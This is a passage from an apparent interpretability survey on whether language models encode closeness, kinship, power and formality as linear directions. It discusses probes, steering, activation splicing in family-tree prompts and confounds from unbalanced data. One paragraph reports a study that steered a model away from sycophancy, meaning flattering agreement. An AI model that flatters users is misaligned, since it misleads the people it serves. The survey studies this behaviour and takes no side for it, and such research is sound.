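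This method measures a model's output and doesn't identify a direction. The formula uses GPT-2's probabilities, which all its layers produce together, and doesn't use activations. A program that only counted word sequences could produce such a score, though it has no activations. A researcher could look for a direction by scoring many texts and fitting a ridge regression from activations to T, but that direction might separate chat from encyclopedia articles rather than track social closeness.

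Pei and Jurgens (2020), in *Quantifying Intimacy in Language*, trained a model to predict how intimate a question is. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the intimacy ratings. Intimacy is related to social closeness, because people adjust the intimacy of their questions to social distance, but it is closer to a measure of what a conversation is about. For example, a doctor may ask a very intimate question of a patient she has just met.

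### Ratings from both sides

A probe for closeness needs labels for pairs of people, but the two people in a pair may see their relationship differently. *PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each pair in its 191 video clips two sets of ratings, one for how A sees the relationship with B and one for how B sees it with A. The ratings run from −2 to +2 on six dimensions, including power, pleasantness and how long the relationship is likely to last.

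The dimension nearest to closeness is called involvement. A cashier you will never meet again is rated −2, a neighbour you have seen a few times −1, an ordinary colleague 0, a friend +1, and a spouse or very close friend +2. Pleasantness is rated separately, so a tense marriage can be high on involvement and low on pleasantness. The clips also include siblings who became strangers after years apart, so being related doesn't determine the rating. But involvement combines familiarity with trust and self-disclosure. Two people who have shared an office for twenty years without discussing their private lives would probably be rated 0, even though they know each other well.

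Suppose a former pupil rates her relationship with a teacher +1, while the teacher barely remembers her and rates it −1. The mutual part is the average of the two ratings, and the one-sided part is half their difference:

m = (r_AB + r_BA)/2 = 0

d = (r_AB − r_BA)/2 = 1

Two ordinary colleagues who both give 0 have the same m, but their d is 0. If A and B trade places, m stays the same and d changes sign, so subtracting one person's score from the other's could represent d but not m.

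These labels are more useful as a template than as a finished test set. GPT-5 produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised about a quarter of them. The researchers warn that GPT-5's answers may have influenced them and that its score on the benchmark may be inflated. GPT-5 matched 60 per cent of the involvement labels on the clips from an existing video collection, where guessing would match 20 per cent.

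Qwen3-32B, a model whose activations researchers can read, matched only 24 per cent when asked for one rating at a time, but 42 per cent when asked for all six together. Its answers therefore depend heavily on how the question is asked, and a low score doesn't show that its activations lack the information. *FriendBench* (2026) also tests how well people and multimodal models infer how familiar two people are with each other. Such benchmarks could supply examples for a probe.

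### The missing experiment

The most direct test would keep the same two people and the same topic, and change only how well they know each other. For example:

- Nadia and Tom met for the first time this morning. Nadia asked Tom to move his car.
- Nadia and Tom have known each other since school. Nadia asked Tom to move his car.

The probe would read the activation at the final full stop, after a last sentence that is the same in both versions. It could still succeed by detecting "first time" or "since school", so the training and test pairs should express familiarity in different ways. For example, a test pair might contrast people exchanging names with people finishing each other's stories. Another check would be whether the direction also separates sentences about a shop that opened this morning from sentences about one that has been there for decades. If it did, it would be tracking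 the passage of time.

Warmth has to vary independently of familiarity, which gives four versions of each scene:

| | Tom answers kindly | Tom answers curtly |
|---|---|---|
| Known each other since school | close, warm | close, cold |
| Met this morning | distant, warm | distant, cold |

A closeness direction should score both versions in the top row above both in the bottom row, while a warmth direction should separate the columns. The most informative comparison is between the curt old acquaintance and the kind new one, because the two directions should rank them in opposite orders. If Tom were Nadia's brother in half of the scenes, including some where the siblings have only just met, the test would also separate closeness from family membership.

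When the familiarity is mutual, swapping the names should leave the score unchanged. One-sided cases need their own scenes, such as one where Nadia has followed Tom's career for years and he has never heard of her. The probe could then be tested on the film scenes, which have more natural dialogue.

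## Is kinship stored as features of words or as links between people?

Kinship is easier to define than closeness. An aunt is a parent's sister or the wife of a parent's sibling, regardless of how close she is to the family. A language model could store kinship as features of words, such as "aunt" meaning a woman one generation up, or as links between people, such as Amelia being James's aunt. The model has to get a link like this from the prompt or recall it from training.

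### Kin terms as bundles of features

Anthropologists often describe kin terms with componential analysis, which gives each term a value on a few features. Tanguy, Fabre and colleagues (2024) did this for 25 French nouns in *Le sens de la famille*. Each noun names a path through the family from one person to another, and its features are the gender of the person at the end and the number of steps of each kind.

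| Term | Gender | Steps up | Steps down | Sibling steps | Marriages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grand-mère (grandmother) | F | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cousin (male cousin) | M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| époux (husband) | M | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| belle-sœur (sister-in-law) | F | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| oncle (uncle) | M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The word "uncle" scores 0.5 for marriage because two of the four paths it covers go through the husband of a parent's sister. The features count steps but ignore their order. A wife's mother and a father's wife both involve one marriage and one step up, so "mother-in-law" and "stepmother" get identical values even though English has separate words for them. French uses *belle-mère* for both.

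If a model stores these features as directions, kin terms should form parallelograms. Suppose gender and generation have one coordinate each, with "father" at (1, 1), "mother" at (−1, 1), "son" at (1, −1) and "daughter" at (−1, −1). Then father − mother and son − daughter are both (2, 0). The parallelogram test turns this into an analogy:

v(mother) − v(father) + v(son) ≈ v(daughter)

Here v(mother) is the vector for "mother", and so on. The researcher computes the left side and checks whether "daughter" is the nearest word. This test can be too easy. If "mother" and "father" have almost the same vector, they nearly cancel, and the result is close to "son". "Daughter" could then be selected merely because it is the nearest neighbour of "son", which the researcher excluded from the candidates. Computing the cosine between the two differences, father − mother and son − daughter, avoids this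 problem.

Tanguy and colleagues tested the weaker claim that nouns with similar features have similar vectors. They trained word2vec, a method that gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, on five collections of French text. These vectors are static embeddings, not language model activations. To limit the influence of grammar, they removed gender endings from the surrounding words and replaced every proper name with the same placeholder. They then used the differences in the five features to predict the cosine between the two vectors in each of the 300 pairs of nouns.

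| Collection | Variation explained by the features | Most important feature | Loss in explained variation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles (*Le Monde*) | 37.5% | marriage | 41% |
| Wikipedia | 36.3% | gender | 50% |
| Academic articles | 29.7% | gender | 33% |
| Novels | 23.8% | steps up | 35% |
| Web pages | 10.9% | marriage | 40% |

In every collection, a difference on any of the five features was associated with lower similarity. Tanguy and colleagues found all these effects statistically significant. However, each noun appears in 24 of the pairs, so the pairs aren't independent and the tests probably overstate the significance. The features explain well under half of the variation, and which feature matters most depends on the kind of text. Even for single words, then, kinship looks like several dimensions, one of which, gender, isn't specific to families.

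Words with similar features can also have similar vectors without forming a parallelogram. For example, "father" and "mother" could be the two ends of a rod, with "son" and "daughter" at the ends of an equally long rod directly above it. If the upper rod turns by 60 degrees, "son" is still closer to "father" than to "mother", and "daughter" is still closer to "mother". But the father-mother and son-daughter differences now have a cosine of only 0.5, so a gender direction fitted to the parents would be 60 degrees off for the children.

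### Relations as maps from one person to another

Features of this kind can't represent Amelia as James's aunt, because she is also somebody's daughter and may be somebody's mother. In 2001, Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton used a method called linear relational embedding for this kind of problem. It gives each person a vector and each relation a matrix, which is a table of numbers that turns one vector into another. If M is the matrix for "mother" and b is the mother of a, then

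M a ≈ b

Training adjusts the vectors and matrices until M a is closer to the vector for a's mother than to anyone else's. If F is the matrix for "father", F M a represents the father of a's mother, and M F a represents the mother of a's father. Multiplying matrices in a different order usually gives a different result, so these two people usually get different vectors, whereas feature counts lose the order of the steps.

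Hernandez and colleagues (2023) looked for similar maps inside language models in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They approximated a model's computation for one relation by

o ≈ W s + b

Here s is the activation at the subject's name, o is the later activation from which the model predicts the answer, and W and b stay the same for every subject. A map of this form reproduced the models' answers for some relations. For others, the models answered correctly but no such map reproduced their answers.

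A map of this kind gives one answer per person, which is a problem for "daughter of". If a woman has two daughters, W s + b can land on only one of them, or somewhere in between. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, allow several answers by giving each relation two matrices, L and R. They call a relation linear if

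L e₁ + R e₂ = 0

holds for the vectors e₁ and e₂ of every related pair and for no unrelated pair. But even this rules out some ordinary families. Suppose Ann is the mother of Carl and Dora, and Bob is the father of Carl but not of Dora. For "parent of", the three true pairs give

L Ann + R Carl = 0
L Ann + R Dora = 0
L Bob + R Carl = 0

Adding the last two equations and subtracting the first gives L Bob + R Dora = 0, so Bob must also be a parent of Dora. An exact linear encoding of parenthood therefore can't represent half-siblings, whatever vectors the model uses.

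The same algebra probably explains much of what Nedumpozhimana and colleagues found. They tested 40 relations between words, using vectors from GloVe, RoBERTa and ModernBERT, on a scale where every unrelated pair had to score at least 1. Relations of grammar and word formation, which pair each word with one other, had an average error of zero. The relation between parts and wholes, which links many words to many others, had an average error of 1.1 to 1.3. However, they measured the error on the same pairs they had used for fitting. The word-formation relations had only 101 to 202 pairs each, while the two vectors in a pair together contain at least 600 numbers, so even random vectors would allow an error of zero.

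### The Polar Probe

Diego-Simón and colleagues score pairs of people directly. For two people i and j, their Polar Probe computes

δᵢⱼ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

where hᵢ and hⱼ are the activations at their names and B is a matrix that the probe learns. The length ‖δᵢⱼ‖ should be small for people with a direct relation and grow with the number of steps between them. The type of relation comes from the cosine between δᵢⱼ and a learned direction pᵣ for each relation r, such as "mother of".

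The researchers trained a separate probe for each of five domains: family trees, the order of mathematical variables, the layout of objects, metro maps, and who follows or helps whom. Each training set had 30 structures described in 20 ways, and each test set had 50 new structures. In the middle layers of the Llama model, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80, and the correlation for relation type reached about 0.50 to 0.70. These figures summarize all five domains, not family trees alone. Both correlations were near zero in a copy of the model with random weights, so the result depends on what the model learned in training.

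The learned directions also affected the model's answers. The researchers translated a relation's direction back into activation space. In the middle layers, adding it to the activation of the person or object that was the correct answer raised the probability of that answer, and subtracting it lowered the probability. The model tended to give the correct answer a lower score when the probe misjudged the type of relation, but not when the probe misjudged whether a relation existed.

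Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can't represent a whole family tree exactly. Part of the problem is again that adding steps ignores their order. If "mother" and "father" each add a fixed step to a person's position, James's maternal grandfather (mother, then father) and his paternal grandmother (father, then mother) would end up at the same point.

Relations that link many people to many others, such as those among three sisters, also cause a problem, so the probe has no direction for siblings. The researchers therefore ask only whether distances and directions work within a small part of the tree. The scores also fell as they added more people or objects to a structure.

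### The Kennedys in Llama-3.1-70B

The families in the Polar Probe experiments are invented, so the prompt has to describe them. In *Generalization from Starvation*, Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024) studied the Kennedys, who appeared in Llama-3.1-70B's training data. They asked the model whether one Kennedy was, for example, the father of another, and recorded the activation at the end of the first person's name. They kept only the people about whom the model answered reliably, which meant getting every question right where the answer was yes, and more than 80 per cent of all questions.

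They compared these activations with what small networks learned from the family tree alone. Some of the networks had two numbers for each person, x and y, and learned only who descends from whom. After different random starts, many of them reached equivalent arrangements, which a simple rule could read:

p(i is an ancestor of j) = σ(xᵢ − xⱼ) · σ(yᵢ − yⱼ)

The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the probability is high only if i has the larger value on both coordinates. For example, put a grandfather at (4, 4), his son at (3, 1), his daughter at (1, 3) and his son's child at (2, 0). The grandfather and the son both have larger values than the child on both coordinates. The daughter, who is the child's aunt, has a larger value on only one, so the rule correctly doesn't count her as an ancestor. With one number per person, any two people with different numbers would count as ancestor and descendant,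 including an aunt and her nephew. Even descent, which is only part of kinship, therefore needs more than one axis.

To compare Llama with a small network, Baek and colleagues took the ten directions along which Llama's activations varied most and fitted a transformation from them to the network's own vectors. They then measured how well the rest of the small network worked with the transformed activations. It worked better with these than with random vectors, both for the real Kennedys and for a family described in the prompt. They needed the random vectors for comparison because a fitted transformation can make even meaningless points line up to some extent. The result shows that Llama's activations contain some of the same family structure, but not that Llama uses the small network's rule.

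Baek and colleagues also say that language models' activations often vary most by gender, and next along directions that carry some information about generation, but they give no numbers. First names usually reveal gender, and a person's gender doesn't link them to anyone in particular. Neither finding explains how a model represents a sister-in-law or an uncle, which the researchers could not work out. The models usually answered questions about such relatives badly unless they could reason step by step.

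### Splicing one family into another

*Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested more directly how models store links between people, using 11 models from the Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 families with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Its prompts were as short as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The instructions told the model to assume that everyone was female, which removes the gender cues that may have helped the Polar Probe. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could generally work out relations that the prompt didn't state, such as that Alice is Carol's grandmother, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

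The researchers recorded a model's activations at every layer while it read two such prompts, then spliced parts of the recordings together. The model answered questions using the spliced activations as if it had read a single prompt. Each experiment had 50 trials, with new names each time.

The researchers tested two hypotheses about what the model stores at "Beth". Under attribute tagging, the activation includes a feature such as "has mother Alice". Under identity–structure binding, the model represents the chain of mothers and daughters without names and attaches each name to a place in it. The researchers recorded the model's activations on a second prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona.", and replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those at the first "Eve". If the new activations carried the tag "has mother Daisy", the model should output Daisy as Eve's mother.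 If they carried only Eve's name and her place in a chain, it should output Alice.

The model's answer was Alice. It also output Carol as Eve's daughter and still output Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so Eve had taken Beth's place in the whole family. When prompted for Alice's daughter, the model split the probability between Beth and Eve. This makes sense because the second sentence still contained Beth's name, and both names now belonged to the same place in the chain.

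The model connected Eve to Carol in the spliced version, which is evidence against the simpler explanation that it stores only the order of the words. If it did, the spliced version would amount to "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", and Eve would have no known daughter. Exchanging the position information for the first two names also made little difference to the model's answers. Qin and colleagues found similar patterns in all 14 kinds of task, including company hierarchies and age comparisons, wherever a model could do the task.

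### A name part plus a role part

If names and places are separate, the activation for a name n in a place s might simply be a sum:

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_sym(s)

The first term depends only on who the person is, and the second only on her role in the chain. (The subscript "sym" is short for symbol, the researchers' term for a place that any name can fill.) Moving a person from role s₁ to role s₂ should then change her activation by the same vector, whoever she is:

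δ = φ_sym(s₂) − φ_sym(s₁)

This is the parallelogram test again, with names and roles instead of gender and generation. Suppose the name parts are (4, 0) for Alice and (0, 4) for Carol, and the role parts are (1, 1) for the first woman in the chain and (2, −1) for the third. Then Alice in first place is (5, 1), Carol in third place is (2, 3), and δ, the third role part minus the first, is (1, −2). Adding δ to Alice in first place gives (6, −1), which is Alice in third place. Subtracting δ from Carol in third place gives (1, 5), which is Carol in first place.

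Qin and colleagues estimated δ from one person, such as Daisy, by subtracting her activation when she came first in a chain from her activation when she came third. They then added δ to the activation of the first woman in a different family and subtracted it from the activation of the third. For most of the models and tasks, the models answered as if the two women had swapped roles. This is good evidence that the models use the two parts, because the researchers changed the activations and measured the models' answers.

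### When does the model work out "grandmother"?

The place of a name in the chain could reflect either prospective or retrospective composition. In prospective composition, the model combines the relations as it reads and gives each person a location in the whole family. In retrospective composition, it stores each stated link separately and combines them only when a question requires it.

Qin and colleagues tested this with two prompts. In "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", she is Alice's sister. The second sentence is the same in both. They replaced the first prompt's activations for the final words, "has daughter Carol", with those from the second prompt. If Carol's activation held her place in the whole family, the model should now treat her as Alice's sister, but if it held only her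 link to Beth, she should still be Alice's granddaughter.

The models generally treated her as the granddaughter, which supports retrospective composition. The exceptions were clearest in the family trees. After the reverse splice in Gemma-3-27B, some answers followed the prompt that had supplied Carol's activations, while another followed the original prompt. The model also had trouble with the relation between Beth and Carol, even though both prompts state it in the same words. This would be surprising if the model had stored only separate links.

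Plots of the activations in Llama-3.1-70B suggest a mixture as well. At the second "daughter", the activations depended on both relations, while at "Carol" they depended mostly on the most recent one. Qin and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on separate links but may also compute some relations in advance. They don't know what determines which of these a model uses for a given question.

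They also examined how later words retrieve the links. Each earlier token has keys, which determine whether a later token retrieves information from it, and values, which are the information retrieved. To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", the model has to find Beth's place from her name, follow the link to her mother's place, and find the name there. Gemma-3-27B needed information about names in only about 200 keys and values, roughly 1 per cent of the total, to answer well.

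The researchers replaced a few of these values, which supply the name for Alice's place, with values from Daisy's prompt. This made Gemma's answers wrong in one direction only. It still output Beth as Alice's daughter, but it now output Daisy as Beth's mother. The edit left the mother-daughter link unchanged and affected the step from a place to a name but not the step from a name to a place, so the model must store the information for these two steps separately.

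### What this means for a single kinship axis

The role-swap vector δ is a direction, so linear structure plays a part in how models handle kinship. But δ leads from one position to another in a particular chain, and the researchers estimated and applied it in prompts with the same relations. They did not show that one vector means "mother of" in every family. A probe trained only on two-sentence chains like these could learn to separate the first woman from the third, and a researcher could easily mistake that difference in position for an axis of kinship.

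One score per person could represent generation within a family, with Alice at the top, Beth in the middle and Carol at the bottom. It couldn't represent the links between people, because Carol's mother, her aunt and a woman of the same generation from another family would all get the same score.

Retrospective composition also makes a failed probe hard to interpret. If the activation at "Carol" contains only her link to Beth, a probe there may not find that Alice is her grandmother, even if the model answers the question correctly. The Polar Probe partly avoids this problem because it reads the names when they are repeated in a question about everyone, after the whole description. By then, the model may have combined some of the links, so the probe's success at recovering distances of several steps doesn't rule out separate links at the first mention of each name.

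### Replacing names and replacing relation words

The models' success with random three-letter names could suggest that they reason about kinship in the abstract. Pashby (2026), in *The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap*, kept the names but replaced the relation words. He generated 500 small families and described each in two ways. In one family, Julia and Ben are siblings and Ben is a parent of Eric. The familiar version uses those words. The other version defines "nuk" as "is a parent of" and "wug" as "are siblings", then gives the same facts as nuk(Ben, Eric) and wug(Julia, Ben). Both versions include each person's sex. In both, the model is asked how Julia is related to Eric, and the correct answer is "aunt".

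The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the models replied without writing out any reasoning.

| Model | Familiar words | Defined nonsense words | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.6 | 29.0 | 35.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 96.8 | 70.2 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.2 | 86.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98.4 | 93.0 | 5.4 |

One family shows how the models go wrong. Adam is married to Kevin, Iris is Kevin's parent, and the models must say how Adam is related to Iris. All four answered "son-in-law" when the prompt used familiar words. When it used the nonsense words, three answered "husband", which is Adam's relation to Kevin, and the fourth answered "brother-in-law".

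The largest and smallest gaps both need qualification. Qwen3.8-27B often gave terms that weren't on the list of accepted answers, such as "grandchild" instead of "granddaughter", and did so more often with nonsense words. When its answer was on the list, it was correct 82.0 per cent of the time with familiar words and 57.3 per cent with nonsense words, although these figures come from different sets of families. Most of the gap for Qwen3.8-Max came from great-aunts and great-uncles. Without them, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

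The nonsense versions are also longer, use a different notation and sometimes list the facts in a different order, so Pashby measured the effect of the whole presentation, not just the vocabulary. With up to 512 tokens for reasoning, the gap almost disappeared in the three smaller models. In a harder version of the task, just listing the 15 possible answers reduced Gemma 4 31B's gap from 35.6 points to 4.0.

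These results are compatible with those of Qin and colleagues, because the two studies changed different parts of the prompt. A model can represent "has daughter" in the same way for Alice and for a random string, yet often fail to turn "nuk" into that representation. Pashby did not examine activations, and he points out that models could have an abstract procedure for combining relations that works only after they have interpreted the words correctly. The studies also used different models and families of different difficulty, as one used a chain of three women, which involves no in-laws or great-uncles.

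The Polar Probe seems to show the opposite pattern, since its scores fell much more with new names than with new relation words. But the new relation words were ordinary ones, such as "offspring of", which the model already knew from training. The test also measured the probe's scores, not the model's answers, and each probe had seen only 13 names. If the additive form also holds where the Polar Probe reads its activations, the difference between two people is

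a(n₁, s₁) − a(n₂, s₂) ≈ [φ_name(n₁) − φ_name(n₂)] + [φ_sym(s₁) − φ_sym(s₂)]

The probe must use the second bracket and ignore the first. It can learn to do this for 13 names and still fail on a new one, even if the model handles the new name correctly.

An experiment could connect the two kinds of replacement by estimating the role-swap vector from prompts that say "has daughter" and applying it to prompts that replace that phrase with a defined nonsense word. It should include only families for which the model answers correctly in both versions. If the vector still swaps the two women's roles, the model forms a similar representation from either wording, and the gap probably arises while it interprets the definitions. If not, the wording of the relation may be part of how the model stores the link.

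## Are power, closeness and formality separate directions or one shared axis?

Most of the experiments on formality, authority, warmth and kinship looked at one property at a time, so they can't show whether a model represents these properties separately. Testing this requires fitting directions for several of them in the same model. Searches of arXiv found no study that does this for power, closeness and formality, although one could exist elsewhere or under different terms. The closest work found is by Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, who score texts for warmth, status, social distance and gender. Their status score contrasts verbs that imply more or less power, such as "demand" and "ask", instead of typical high- and low-status speakers, because those speakers were mostly occupations, which are associated with particular topics. But all four scores come from GPT-2's predictions, not from directions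 in its activations.

### What "separate" can mean

Two properties can be separate in a model in three senses. Their directions may have a cosine similarity near zero. The probe for each property may fail to predict the other, so that a power probe can't distinguish formal texts from casual ones. Or an intervention may change one behaviour without changing the other, for example by making a reply more deferential but no more formal.

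Some concepts seem to be separate in all three senses. In LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found that the directions for most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular, using a measure of angle they designed for this purpose. The French⇒Spanish direction separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. Adding the male⇒female direction made "queen" more probable relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king".

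The three tests can also disagree. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) compares manually extracted vectors that make a model imitate an author's style with vectors predicted by a trained network. The average cosine between the two was between −0.03 and −0.05 at every layer, yet they worked about equally well. So a cosine near zero doesn't show that two directions control different properties. Conversely, Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions were nearly identical but often had different effects when removed.

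Making two vectors perpendicular doesn't guarantee that their effects are separate either. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tried to make a model warmer and less sycophantic (less inclined to flatter and agree) at the same time. The combination lowered warmth even after the researchers removed the sycophancy component from the warmth vector. Steering against sycophancy lowered warmth by itself, so the side effect didn't come from overlap between the two vectors.

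In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), changing one coordinate in Qwen3.5-4B shifted both the warmth and the interpersonal distance of the replies. The effect was larger when the model played a fixed character than when it did ordinary assistant tasks. This joint shift fails the third test of separation, but the model may still represent warmth and closeness separately, because readers may assume that a warm message comes from someone close.

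### Why the angle depends on the inner product

The cosine between two directions is hard to interpret even when both are reliable, because it depends on the coordinates. Suppose a model uses two-dimensional vectors and, at its last layer, scores each word by taking the dot product of the activation and the word's stored vector. Among the stored vectors, power varies along (1, 1) and formality along the perpendicular direction (1, −1).

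If we now multiply the first coordinate of every stored vector by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every activation by 3, power runs along (3, 1) and formality along (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. An activation of (6, 2) becomes (2, 2), but its dot products with the two directions are still 8 and 4. The model makes the same predictions in both versions. Training depends only on those predictions, so it doesn't favor a cosine of 0 over one of 0.8.

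A cosine uses the ordinary inner product, the same calculation that gives a projection score. Park and colleagues replace it with a causal inner product, which they define as one that gives zero for every pair of causally separable concepts. They estimate it from the stored vectors γ of the whole vocabulary:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the stored vectors across the vocabulary. Suppose both coordinates in the example originally had a variance of 1 and were uncorrelated. The product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) is then 1 − 1 = 0. After the stretch, the first coordinate has a variance of 9, so its term is divided by 9, and the product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1 = 0. The result no longer depends on the choice of coordinates. The same calculation is called whitening when done in two steps, first rescaling the vectors to the same spread in every direction and then taking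 ordinary products.

The formula relies on Park and colleagues' assumption that the scores for separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. They assume this because knowing that a random word is French, for example, gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Many inner products satisfy this assumption, and they chose the simplest. The assumption is less safe for power and formality. A writer can combine the two freely, which makes them separable, but words for people of high rank ("ambassador", "Excellency") may be more formal on average than words for people of low rank.

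The causal inner product also connects reading and steering. If d is a concept's direction among the stored vectors, then adding Cov(γ)⁻¹d to an activation should produce that concept. Park and colleagues made their steering vectors this way.

Their method also finds associations between some concepts. The ten concepts about verb forms overlapped with one another, as did the four pairs of languages. The direction for capital letters overlapped with every pair of languages except French and Spanish, perhaps because those two have similar rules for capitals. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the same approach. It treats values near zero as a sign that concepts are approximately separable, and larger, structured values as a sign that they are still associated.

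However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, an online critique, argues that whitening makes almost everything look perpendicular. If whitening preserved meaning, words for joy should have negative scores along a direction for sadness, but their scores were spread around zero. Five made-up categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave similar results, and so did random vectors from an untrained model. In a space with at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. Real models have far more words than dimensions, but their spaces are large enough for most vectors to become nearly perpendicular.

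A near-zero causal inner product between power and formality would therefore be weak evidence that they are separate. A clearly non-zero one would be more informative. The critique doesn't undermine every use of whitening. In their later paper on taxonomies, Park and colleagues computed a direction for each category from some of its words and tested it on the others. The test words scored near 1 along the direction and random words scored near 0, and this pattern disappeared when the stored vectors were shuffled among the words. That result concerns whether a direction exists, not the angle between two directions.

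The causal inner product also applies only to the last layer, whereas many of the social probes read activations from middle layers. A researcher could whiten those activations with their covariance, but Park and colleagues leave the middle layers to future work, so separable concepts aren't guaranteed to be perpendicular there even after whitening. Yao and colleagues distinguish versions of the linear representation hypothesis by which representations each version treats as the same. If two representations count as the same whenever an invertible matrix converts one into the other, the raw cosine between two directions isn't a property of the representation.

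Cosines between whole activations can be misleading too. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) compared methods for identifying which of 30 personas an activation belonged to. In the Llama model, linear probes had an AUROC of 0.97, but comparing activations by cosine gave only about 0.77. Using only the ten dimensions most important for the probes raised the cosine method's AUROC to 0.91. Two texts could likewise have very similar activations overall and still differ clearly along a direction for power.

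### How unbalanced texts can merge two directions

Even with a suitable inner product, two separate directions will look alike if the properties vary together in the training texts, as social properties usually do. *Computational Sociolinguistics* (2015), a survey, notes that Brown and Levinson's theory predicts speakers will be less polite to people they have power over. Earlier studies of power in text often used emails from Enron, an American energy company, with labels based on its organizational structure. A probe trained on these emails could easily learn politeness along with rank.

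Suppose a model represents power and formality perfectly, along perpendicular unit directions. Each text has the activation (p, f), where p is 1 if the text addresses a superior (high power) and −1 if it addresses a subordinate (low power), and f is 1 if the text is formal and −1 if it is casual. Half of the texts are high-power, and 80 per cent of those are formal, compared with 20 per cent of the low-power texts.

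The average formality of the high-power texts is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so their average activation is (1, 0.6). The average for the low-power texts is (−1, −0.6). The difference of means is (2, 1.2), which has the same direction as (1, 0.6). The same calculation for formality gives (0.6, 1), and the cosine between the two fitted directions is

(1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1² + 0.6²) = 1.2 / 1.36 ≈ 0.88

With balanced data, in which half of the texts in each power class are formal, the cosine is 0. The model is the same in both cases. The other two tests of separation are misleading in the same way:

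| | 80% and 20% formal | 50% and 50% formal |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted power direction | (1, 0.6) | (1, 0) |
| Fitted formality direction | (0.6, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Cosine | 0.88 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a probe that reads only p on the formality labels | 80% | 50% |
| Formality added by steering power up by 1 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the researcher had labelled the texts by the writer's power instead of the reader's, the percentages might be reversed, with 20 per cent of high-power texts and 80 per cent of low-power texts being formal. The cosine between the power and formality directions would then be −0.88, so they would appear nearly opposite.

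Testing on balanced texts can miss the problem if the researcher measures accuracy instead of AUROC. On these texts, the direction (1, 0.6) gives formal texts scores of 1.6 or −0.4 and casual texts scores of 0.4 or −1.6. With a threshold of zero, it classifies formality with 50 per cent accuracy, which is no better than chance. But its AUROC for formality is 0.75, because a formal text outscores a casual one in three of the four possible pairings.

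A classifier reduces the contamination but may not remove it. In this example, a lightly penalized logistic regression would find the correct power direction, (1, 0), because p alone separates the classes. But if both coordinates also had independent noise with a variance of 1, correcting fully for the variation within each class, as Sadeghi and Becker's formula does with λ = 0, would give (1, 0.37) for power and (0.37, 1) for formality. These directions still have a cosine of 0.65.

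Closeness and power can appear related because each is correlated with formality, even if they are independent of each other. Suppose that texts to distant superiors are always formal, texts to close subordinates never are, and half of all other texts are. If all four kinds of relationship are equally common, then in coordinates of power, closeness and formality, the power direction is (1, 0, 0.5) and the closeness direction is (0, 1, −0.5), so their cosine is −0.2. This cosine comes only from how people write, but a researcher might conclude from it that the model treats power and closeness as partly opposed. Balancing formality across the relationships removes this effect and is one of the controls a real experiment would need.

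### Do people use one dimension or several?

People judge relationships along several dimensions. *The conceptual structure of human relationships across modern and historical cultures* (Cheng, Popal and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys and laboratory tasks with 20,427 participants, along with an analysis of historical texts. In the first survey, 1,065 Americans rated 159 relationships, such as siblings, business rivals, and officer and soldier, on 30 features taken from 15 theories. Principal component analysis reduced the ratings to five dimensions, which accounted for 82 per cent of the variance.

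| Dimension | Contrast | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | co-workers against wife and husband | 25.4% |
| Exchange | dealer and buyer against brother and sister | 17.5% |
| Valence | church members against bully and victim | 16.6% |
| Activeness | siblings against strangers | 15.7% |
| Equality | pen friends against man and God | 7.4% |

The same five dimensions appeared in surveys from 19 world regions. Formality and equality are separate here, but closeness doesn't correspond neatly to one dimension. Activeness runs from close to distant relationships, but it mostly describes how active, simultaneous and physically near the interaction is. The informal end of formality includes private, emotional relationships such as parent and infant, so it also captures part of closeness. The meaning of closeness also varied between cultures. American participants rated ancestor and descendant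 as a distant relationship, while Chinese participants rated it as less distant, which Cheng, Popal and colleagues attribute to ancestor veneration.

The separation between formality and equality is partly a product of the method, because principal component analysis produces uncorrelated components. Cheng, Popal and colleagues found the same five dimensions with three other techniques, including factor analysis, so the dimensions themselves don't depend on principal component analysis. They show that the ratings vary in more than one way, but formality and equality could still be related in everyday life. When participants sorted the relationships into groups, those based on power formed a branch of the public, formal ones, which suggests that people often associate power with formality.

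Equality also differs somewhat from power, because it measures only whether two people have equal power. An officer and a soldier get the same value in either order, so a model could represent this dimension well without representing which of them is in charge.

### Twenty-eight axes and three components

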